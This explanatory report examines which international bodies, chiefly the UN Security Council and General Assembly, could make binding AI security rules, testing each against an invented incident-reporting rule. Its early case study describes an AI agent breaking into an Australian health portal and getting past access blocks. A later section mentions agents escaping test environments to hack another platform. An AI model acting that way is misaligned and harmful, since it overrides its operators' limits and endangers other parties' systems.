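# Which international forums can produce binding rules on AI security

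## How a rule comes to bind states, and what AI security covers

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are either legally binding or political commitments. States have a legal duty to follow a binding rule, and breaking one breaches international law. A political commitment is a promise by governments or companies that creates no legal duty. There is no world legislature to pass an AI law, so states make binding rules by agreeing to them or by setting up bodies whose decisions they agree in advance to obey. Many forums have taken up AI, including the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), arms talks in Geneva, European institutions, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and a series of summits. They have mostly produced political commitments.

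### The risks, and one incident that crossed a border

AI security risk means danger to states or the public from AI through weapons, cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, theft of models, or systems escaping human control. Diplomats have talked longest about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, told podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that UN discussion of these weapons goes back to 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised them.

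The remaining risks centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Such a model can search software for flaws and write code to exploit them. If someone with little laboratory training is trying to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, it may be able to help them past the point where a textbook would leave them stuck. The trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it can remove its safeguards and run it. A model working as an agent, taking many steps on its own towards a goal, can take unauthorised actions before anyone notices.

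Governments rank these dangers differently. Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, recalled that some developing countries asked whether "safety" was a way of keeping the technology from them. She now sees more agreement that risk needs to be managed. The suspicion still matters for any binding rule, because a state that sees a security rule as a barrier to access has a reason not to join.

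An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates the subject. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the US company OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent got past repeated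 access blocks on the way in.

The harm seems to have been slight, as OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the warning was slow to reach the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September, a week before OpenAI gave formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report carried by Head Topics. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

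Australia can pass a law against this, and plans to, but the company, its staff, its logs and the agent were under another country's jurisdiction. Australia has leverage over OpenAI because OpenAI wants to do business there. It has much less over a developer with no Australian customers or assets, and its law does not protect the next country whose portal an agent enters. American law could require a developer to report to the US government, but that would not oblige the US government to notify Australia.

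### What existing law already covers

Existing treaties already restrict some uses of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for toxic chemicals, and also forbids helping anyone else to make such weapons. Both prohibitions depend on purpose and apply whatever tools are used, so a government that used a frontier model to design a weapon pathogen would break the first convention. Both also require each party to stop people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids. It is much less clear how far that obliges a government to control a general-purpose model that might help someone make such a weapon, because neither text mentions these models and each party chooses its own means of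 compliance.

The laws of war apply to AI in the same indirect way. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties still apply when software picks the target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This plainly covers autonomous weapons. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and the United States has never ratified the protocol, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

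None of this applies to the Australian case, which involved no weapon and no armed conflict. The closest thing to a relevant rule is a general one from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this extends to computer intrusions. The rule is also hard to apply when no developer has told the government about an intrusion, because it covers only what a state knowingly allows.

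The weapons conventions, the laws of war and Article 36 therefore leave a gap, mostly in what happens before a model is used. They do not oblige a state to make developers test a frontier model, protect it from theft, or disclose when it does something unintended abroad.

### An invented rule to test the forums with

This report uses an invented incident-reporting rule as its example for each forum. The rule would require every state to make AI developers on its territory report serious incidents, and to warn affected states within 72 hours.

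In the Australian case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. For the first 54 of them, up to 12 August, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the breach, and Australia's own systems had missed it too. A reporting duty could not have shortened that period, because nobody can report a breach they haven't noticed. It could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and probably the nine days the news then took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, since a warning between governments would have gone to someone whose job was to read it.

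Even 72 hours may be too long. In the report that Head Topics carried, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that software flaws are now exploited about ten hours after they are detected, whereas before AI it took two and a half years. If he is even roughly right, a warning on the third day would mostly help with recovery after an attack.

### Consent, and bodies with power to decide

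States usually turn such a rule into law by making a treaty, which is a written agreement between states, under any name, that they intend to be governed by international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of the content as existing law.

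States first adopt the text of a treaty, which settles its wording but does not bind them. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Weapons talks often use consensus instead, meaning that a text is adopted without a vote if no state formally objects, so a single state can block it.

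Each state then has to consent for itself. Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, it can do so by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means the states agree on. For a simple agreement between two governments, signature alone can bind them the same day. Large treaties nearly always also require ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding, usually after domestic approval. Signing a treaty of that kind commits a state to less. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as a sign of willingness to continue the process, with the one legal effect that the signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 18, a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

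The last step is entry into force, when a treaty begins to bind its parties. The text normally sets the number of ratifications required. If it doesn't, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications and took more than ten years to enter into force, from its adoption in May 1969 to January 1980. That is a worrying precedent for a technology that changes by the month, but the law doesn't prevent governments from moving faster, and Article 25 allows them to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

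From then on, under Article 26, the treaty binds the parties and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state may enter a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. For example, a government might accept the incident-reporting rule but exempt its military laboratories, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to object.

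Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept the obligation expressly and in writing. If 190 states ratified the incident-reporting rule and the United States did not, an American company could have an accident in any of those states and the treaty would not require the United States to report it to any of them.

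A second route avoids a new round of ratifications: states sometimes use a treaty to empower a body to make decisions that bind them later. The UN Charter gives the Security Council this power over all member states, and some technical agencies can issue rules that bind each member that does not object by a deadline. This route still depends on consent, but states gave it once, when they joined, and a later decision can bind a government that dislikes it. Governments therefore carefully draft each body's mandate, the written authority that sets out what it may discuss, negotiate or decide, and they are slow to accept that a mandate written for something else covers AI.

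The third source is custom, which forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Custom binds even states that have signed nothing, and Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become custom in this way.

### Telling a treaty from a promise

Governments issue many joint texts about AI, and a text's title does not show whether it is law. Article 2 defines a treaty without regard to "its particular designation". The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* covers conventions, charters, protocols, declarations, memoranda of understanding and exchanges of notes, among others. Two judgments show how the International Court of Justice decides which texts are binding.

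The Aegean Sea case arose from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the seabed. On 31 May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled. It recorded their decision that the International Court should resolve the dispute. Greece took this as Turkey's acceptance of the court's authority and sued the following year. Turkey replied that a communiqué is not an agreement. The International Court of Justice (1978) held that no rule prevents a communiqué from being a treaty. Whether it is one depends on the nature of the act it records, which a court must determine by looking "above all to its actual terms and to the particular circumstances" of its drafting. Greece lost on that test, by 12 votes to 2. Turkey had said for months that it would go to court only jointly, under a special agreement defining the issues. The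 communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts on the same seabed, which would have been odd if Turkey had just agreed to let Greece sue at once. Greece itself had afterwards described a special agreement as necessary.

Sixteen years later, the same test gave the opposite result in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed a paper headed "Minutes" about a dispute over islands and sea boundaries. It reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, and provided for the dispute to go to court after that. After Qatar went to court, Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had been prepared to sign only a record of a political understanding, and that his country's constitution would not have let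 him do otherwise. The court held by 15 votes to 1 that the Minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted. Having signed such a text, the minister could not later say he had intended only a political understanding. Qatar's six-month delay in registering the Minutes with the UN did not affect their validity.

The judgments are a little hard to reconcile. In 1978 the judges examined diplomatic notes to establish what Turkey had been willing to accept, but in 1994 they found it unnecessary to ask what the ministers had intended. The best explanation is probably that intention counts when it is shown by the text and the dealings around it at the time, and that a minister's account given a year and a half later, during a lawsuit, counts for very little.

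Drafters who want no legal duty write "intend to" instead of "shall", leave out any clause on ratification or entry into force, and often state that the text is not legally binding. A summit declaration in which leaders "aim to improve the timely sharing of information on AI incidents" creates no duty to share anything. But a signed "Joint Statement" might well be a treaty if two governments agree in it that each shall notify the other of such incidents within 72 hours, starting on a named date.

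### Five questions inside the word "binding"

A text can pass the court's test and still have very little effect. People who ask whether a rule is binding are usually asking several questions at once, and the answers can differ.

A treaty binds its parties, and even a long list of parties may not include the two or three states where the frontier developers are based.

The precision of the duty also matters. "Within 72 hours" is precise if the text fixes when the period begins, but "serious incident" is vague. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" in September and later described the hack as minor. An American official applying the incident-reporting rule in good faith could have classified it as serious or not.

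A rule can bind states without providing a way to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate in The Hague, but the Biological Weapons Convention, whose prohibition is equally binding, has none. Reporting duties are hard to check because outsiders can't tell an unreported incident from no incident. Australia, for example, learned of its own breach from the company responsible.

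When a state breaches a binding rule, the injured state has a legal right to demand that it stop the violation and make good the damage. The injured state cannot always take this claim to court, because the International Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. That is why the Aegean judgment did not decide who owned the seabed. A treaty can include a clause sending disputes to court, or set up its own penalties, but many do neither.

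Finally, a treaty between states places no duty on a company such as OpenAI. It obliges each party to pass or use national law that does. Australia is now developing such law without a treaty. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The plans include a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and possibly a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the review's findings remain unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic, another US developer, both told the Australian parliament that they support compulsory reporting of incidents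 that AI agents cause, according to a Romanian news report, *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

Until that law exists, Australia has little to enforce. According to the report on Head Topics, the agent reached the data "without breaking any current law". That may be an overstatement, since the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But the same report says OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences, and a treaty alone would not change that. If a government ratified the incident-reporting rule and its parliament then refused to pass the statute, the state would breach international law, and the developer would still have no duty to report.

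## The Security Council: power to bind every state, and its meetings on AI

The UN Security Council has the widest reach of the bodies that can bind states without a new round of ratifications. A single binding resolution could require all 193 UN members to follow the incident-reporting rule.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Security Council is best known for negotiation, sanctions, peacekeeping missions and permission to use force, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes. It is less well known for ordering every state to pass laws, which it did against terrorist financing in 2001 and against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004. Its only action on AI so far has been to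 hold meetings.

### How fifteen votes become everyone's duty

The Security Council's power to bind states comes from the UN Charter of 1945, a treaty that binds every UN member. Under Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, so it could address an AI rule to every member or just to the few states where frontier developers work.

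Most binding orders rest on Chapter VII of the Charter, which works in two steps. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council has read the word broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although no enemy was involved.

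Once it has found a threat, the Council can impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. The article doesn't mention ordering states to pass laws, but its list seems to be open. In the 1995 Tadić case, the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the Council could create a court, which Article 41 doesn't mention either. The judges held that the listed measures are only examples.

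Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. In 1992, Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty let it try two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing itself, but the Council ordered it to cooperate with American and British demands for their surrender. The International Court of Justice refused Libya interim protection because the Council's order appeared, at that preliminary stage, to prevail over the treaty. If the Council adopted the incident-reporting rule, a government could not use a secrecy agreement with a third country as a reason not to warn a neighbour.

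Under Article 27, decisions on procedure, such as what to discuss, need nine votes from any of the fifteen members. All other decisions need nine votes including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which gives each of the five a veto. Any seven members can also defeat a text by withholding their votes, because only eight remain. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when the Council imposes measures under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto a Chapter VII order about its own companies.

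A permanent member's abstention does not block a Council decision, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five permanent members to vote yes. The Council has followed this practice since its early years, and South Africa challenged it unsuccessfully before the International Court in the Namibia case of 1971. A permanent member that dislikes a text can therefore abstain and let it pass without endorsing it, but it is still bound by any duty the text creates.

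### The verb that makes a duty

Much of what the Council adopts is not binding, and the Namibia case is the main authority on how to tell which parts are. South Africa had governed Namibia under a mandate and refused to leave after the General Assembly ended it in 1966. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon other states to avoid dealings with South Africa that implied otherwise. It then asked the International Court of Justice what the legal consequences were for those states.

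The judges advised that states had to comply, although the Council had not invoked Chapter VII. Whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles that the Council relied on, and other circumstances. Britain disputed this broad reading. Drafters who want to create a duty now usually avoid the dispute by citing Chapter VII and writing that the Council "decides" that states "shall" do something. "Calls upon", "urges" and "encourages" normally indicate a request.

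Two resolutions on air passengers show how the Council's choice of verb can determine whether states are legally bound. In 2014, worried about people travelling to join armed groups in Syria and Iraq, the Council called upon states to make airlines hand over passenger details before arrival. In December 2017, in resolution 2396, it decided that they shall do so. Governments had been free to ignore the 2014 request, but resolution 2396 legally required them to make private companies send data to the authorities. This duty is similar in form to the first half of the incident-reporting rule.

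### Two resolutions that told every state to legislate

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered all states, with no end date, to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. Earlier Chapter VII resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict.

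The Council could act quickly partly because many of the financing duties had already been drafted for a 1999 treaty. Only four states had ratified that treaty by then, and it needed 22 to enter into force, but the Council made these duties binding on every state. It did not define terrorism, a term governments had argued over for decades, so each state applied the duties using its own definition.

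Resolution 1540 took longer to adopt. President George W. Bush proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the permanent members negotiated among themselves for about six months before the ten elected members formally received a draft in late March 2004. The danger had become more concrete that February, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. China had the drafters remove a reference to intercepting shipments, which it feared would authorise boarding ships at sea. After complaints that fifteen states were writing law for the rest, the Council held an open debate on 22 April, at which around fifty countries spoke. It adopted the text unanimously on 28 April.

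The resolution creates three main duties. States must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. They must also control the materials involved by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. A non-state actor is any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term covers a company as well as a terrorist cell.

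Resolution 1540 already applies to some uses of AI. It requires states to have laws against designing a pathogen as a weapon, whether the designer uses a frontier model or any other tool. Its controls on materials also cover "technology" that could be used to design these weapons, if that technology is covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A state that put a dangerous model's files on its own list could argue that the resolution requires it to guard them. But the resolution does not require developers to test their models, or governments to tell neighbouring states when a model has misbehaved.

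The Council set up a committee of its fifteen members to follow progress. The committee was first set up for two years and has been extended repeatedly, most recently to 2032. A small group of experts helps the committee record each country's laws and match states that need assistance with those offering it. The committee does not investigate violations.

The Council asked states to describe their measures within six months. Two years after the vote, 129 had reported and 62 had not. By the committee's 2022 review, 185 of 193 had. These reports are weak evidence of the resolution's effect, since a state can list a law that no official enforces. Laws passed by reluctant governments are better evidence. Pakistan, which had doubted the Council's right to legislate, passed an export-control act in September 2004, and India, which had also objected, passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in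 2005. But Pakistan was also responding to the Khan scandal, and India hoped for nuclear trade with the United States, so the resolution deserves only part of the credit.

Both resolutions are awkward precedents for a rule about reporting. They used "decides" for the duty to legislate, but only "calls upon" for the reports that would show others whether a state had done so.

### May fifteen states write law for the rest?

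In the 2004 debate on resolution 1540, India told the Council that it would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters within its parliament's authority. Pakistan voted for the resolution but said that the Council could not legislate for the world. Both objected mainly to how the rules were made. States can negotiate a treaty and then decline to join it, and the Council had removed both options.

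Legal scholars have based the objection on the Charter's text. In *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), Matthew Happold argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. He read Chapter VII as allowing the Council to deal with particular threats. A general, permanent code against terrorism was, in his view, legislation, which the Charter gave no organ the power to enact. Björn Elberling reached a similar conclusion in *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council* (2005) ("ultra vires" means beyond a body's legal powers). No court routinely reviews Council resolutions, so a state that thinks one is unlawful has no obvious place to challenge it.

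Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, had welcomed the change in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), because treaties take years and the states that matter most can stay out. He thought the new power could fill urgent gaps if the Council used it sparingly and with regard for the interests of states in general. Stefan Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) defends the power more fully, arguing that Article 39 does not require a threat to be tied to one place and that Article 41 leaves the choice of measures open. Talmon also argued that each law must answer a genuine threat to the peace, go no further than the threat requires, and reflect the general will of the member states. In his view, the Council may legislate on a single urgent problem but may not take over lawmaking on a whole subject.

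The defenders have the stronger argument about legality, mainly because states went along with the resolutions. All UN members sent the Council a first report on resolution 1373, and governments have changed their laws to comply with both resolutions. Critics can fairly answer that a small state has little choice when the Council gives an order. Their case is stronger on legitimacy, because the five permanent members can veto any rule that would burden them, so the laws that emerge will tend to burden others. The Council has also kept its general legislation largely to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where no government openly defends the people it is aimed at. AI developers, by contrast, are large, lawful companies, and the leading ones are based in two of the states that hold a veto.

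### What the Council has done on AI

No member can veto the scheduling of a discussion, because it is a procedural matter. The presidency rotates monthly among members, giving the government that holds it a chance to promote a subject. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024. Members also met in the informal "Arria" format, including a session that Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted in December 2023.

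Speakers at the 2023 meeting described both the promise and the danger of AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Britain argued that AI crosses borders and needs shared governance. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all, and wanted experts in specialised bodies to spend years on it first. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed creating a new UN agency for AI.

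The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the Council's meeting on AI in December 2024, and by then the United States was presenting itself as a leader on common rules. In his statement *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British delegate, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject.

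The United States abandoned that position after its change of president. South Korea convened the next debate on 24 September 2025, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records an American delegate saying that his country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. China wanted consensus on global governance. Russia spoke about the gap between rich and poor countries, France about using AI for peace and the common good, and Britain about resilience. Poland, which had no seat on the Council, came closest to calling for Council legislation. Its president said that the Council could take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict.

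Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a leading voice on AI risk, told the same meeting that agreements between states that distrust one another must be verifiable. He said engineers were still developing ways to verify them, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

On 31 December 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Council as a whole did not adopt. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the drafters took no position on AI governance, and attributes their caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in it.

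### The 2026 meetings

France convened ministers on 23 September 2026, during its presidency of the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two incidents made the subject more concrete. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, who was also in New York, disclosed the Medicare breach.

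The speakers included three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, along with Bengio, who now co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created. Amodei called for common testing standards and international mechanisms to report serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Those mechanisms would be very like the incident-reporting rule. Hugging Face had been the victim of an incident. Delangue wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported.

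Amodei also urged the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would be a sensible first step politically. But resolution 1540 already requires every state to outlaw making those weapons by any means, so the ban would add little law, whereas a duty to report incidents would be new.

France made the fullest case for the Council's involvement. It argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, which would bring the technology under the Council's responsibility for peace and security. According to the Chinese state news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He does not seem to have asked the Council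 to impose such rules.

Britain was sympathetic but looked elsewhere for the rules. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told members that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" the protection of their people, and need to see what developers are doing. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he spoke of working towards a single set of global principles and standards, and of making AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

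The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He said Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. But The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices so that governments can build their own capacity.

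China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also criticized exclusive technology blocs that protect the dominance of a few powers and make countries choose sides, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He was clearly referring to the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though he did not name it.

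Russia objected to the venue. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to impose an approach that entrenches their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. He wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed in the UN's new cyber forum and military AI in the Geneva weapons talks. He added that Russia did not oppose dialogue between governments on AI, as long as it was inclusive and proceeded by consensus. His remarks appear in РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a Russian legal news report. His point about representation is fair, and many developing countries share it. But moving the subject to a forum that works by consensus would not make a rule easier to get, since any participant could block it.

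Latvia convened the next debate on 24 November 2026, and its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it. The debate had a wider subject, "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He pointed to the General Assembly's new dialogue and scientific panel as the way to achieve these, and did not ask the Council to legislate. The published accounts focus on him and on countries without a veto, such as India and Vietnam, and report no shift by any permanent member.

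Six days earlier, an informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026), which may be a more lasting change. The group cannot bind anyone, but it gives interested members somewhere to work on a text between presidencies.

None of these meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement, and the Council seems never to have adopted either specifically on AI. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and normally creates no legal duty. The Council issued one in October 2024 on scientific developments in general. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt another on 11 September 2026, this time on terrorism, after reportedly tense talks over its language on technology. Even if that text mentions AI, its subject is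 terrorists' use of technology, and it would not require developers or their governments to report anything.

### Taking the incident-reporting rule to a vote

If France drafted the rule as a resolution, the Council would first have to find a threat to peace under Article 39. The Medicare breach would hardly qualify because it did little harm, but the Council need not rely on a single event. In 2004 it found that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat to peace. France could propose a similar finding about advanced AI systems that escape human control or help non-state actors attack other countries. The Council's practice would support such a finding, and no court would be likely to overturn it.

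The operative part might say that the Council, acting under Chapter VII, decides that all states shall adopt and enforce the necessary reporting laws and shall give the 72-hour warning. The drafters would have to settle which incidents count as serious and when the 72 hours begin. If they began only when the government heard of an incident, OpenAI's 29 days of silence over the Medicare breach would not have counted against the United States. The Council could draw on a finished treaty when it acted on terrorist financing in 2001, but it has none on AI incidents.

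France would need eight more votes and no veto. Britain would probably support the aim, given Miliband's emphasis on visibility. China's stated position is compatible with a duty to warn, since Fu asked for emergency response and cross-border cooperation. It is much less certain that China would accept a legal duty to disclose failures at Chinese laboratories, and it could abstain. Russia has said that the subject belongs elsewhere, so to be consistent it would have to oppose the draft or at least abstain.

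The American objection is the hardest to overcome. Each country would write and enforce its own statute, so the rule would not create the global regulator that Kratsios warned about. But the Council would be telling Congress to pass one, and he had said that Americans' own representatives decide what to regulate. Washington objects to the UN imposing a duty to exchange warnings, not to exchanging them. In the same week, it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. As things stand, an American veto is close to certain, and France would probably never call the vote, since diplomats seldom spend months on a text that a permanent member has promised to reject.

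If the draft were softened to "calls upon", the United States might not veto it. The result would be a political commitment endorsed by the Council.

The position could change. The United States led the push for resolutions 1373 and 1540. It was happy for the Council to legislate when the danger came from terrorists and smugglers and when American law already did most of what the text required. An attack by a terrorist group using a stolen model might bring back those conditions, and the Council could then act quickly, as it did in 2001. The resulting rule would probably cover theft and misuse. The United States would find it harder to accept a duty on American developers to disclose their own accidents, though this would be easier after Congress had passed such a law at home.

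Even if the Council adopted the rule, American courts might not enforce it without a statute. In Diggs v. Richardson (1976), a federal appeals court refused to let private plaintiffs enforce a Council resolution on Namibia, because the text was not written to give individuals rights in domestic courts. If the United States then failed to legislate, or withheld a warning, Australia could complain to the Council, but the United States could veto any penalty. Australia also could not easily go to the International Court of Justice, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of that court's authority in the 1980s.

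## The General Assembly: large majorities, recommendations and new bodies

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, so a majority can outvote the United States and Russia, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2025. The Assembly could endorse the incident-reporting rule in the same way, but its vote would not oblige any government to report an incident.

### What the Charter lets the Assembly decide

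Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let the Assembly address a very wide range of subjects but give it little power over them. Under Article 10, it may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to members or to the Security Council. Article 11 mentions disarmament, but requires the Assembly to refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Council. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute the Council is handling unless the Council asks, though members now interpret this loosely. Article 13 directs it to start studies and encourage the development of international law, and Article 14 lets it recommend ways to settle dangerous situations peacefully.

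Under all of these articles, the Assembly can only recommend. Members promised in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, but made no such promise about the Assembly's. The omission was deliberate. The 1945 conference that drafted the Charter voted 26 to 1 against a Philippine proposal to let the Assembly enact rules of international law, subject to the Council's approval.

The Assembly has binding powers over the UN's own affairs. Under Article 17 it approves the budget and sets the share each member must pay. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they considered unlawful, but in 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the organisation. Under Article 22 the Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies. It could therefore set up an office to receive AI incident reports and require every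 member to help pay for it, but it could not require any member to submit reports.

In 1966 the Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia, a rare case of an Assembly resolution with legal effect outside the UN. The International Court of Justice accepted that effect because the Assembly had taken over supervision of the mandate from the League of Nations. The Assembly has no comparable authority over AI developers or the governments that host them.

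Under Article 18, recommendations on peace and security and decisions on budget questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Most other decisions need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a text can pass by a wide margin even when many governments abstain.

### The votes on weapons and military AI

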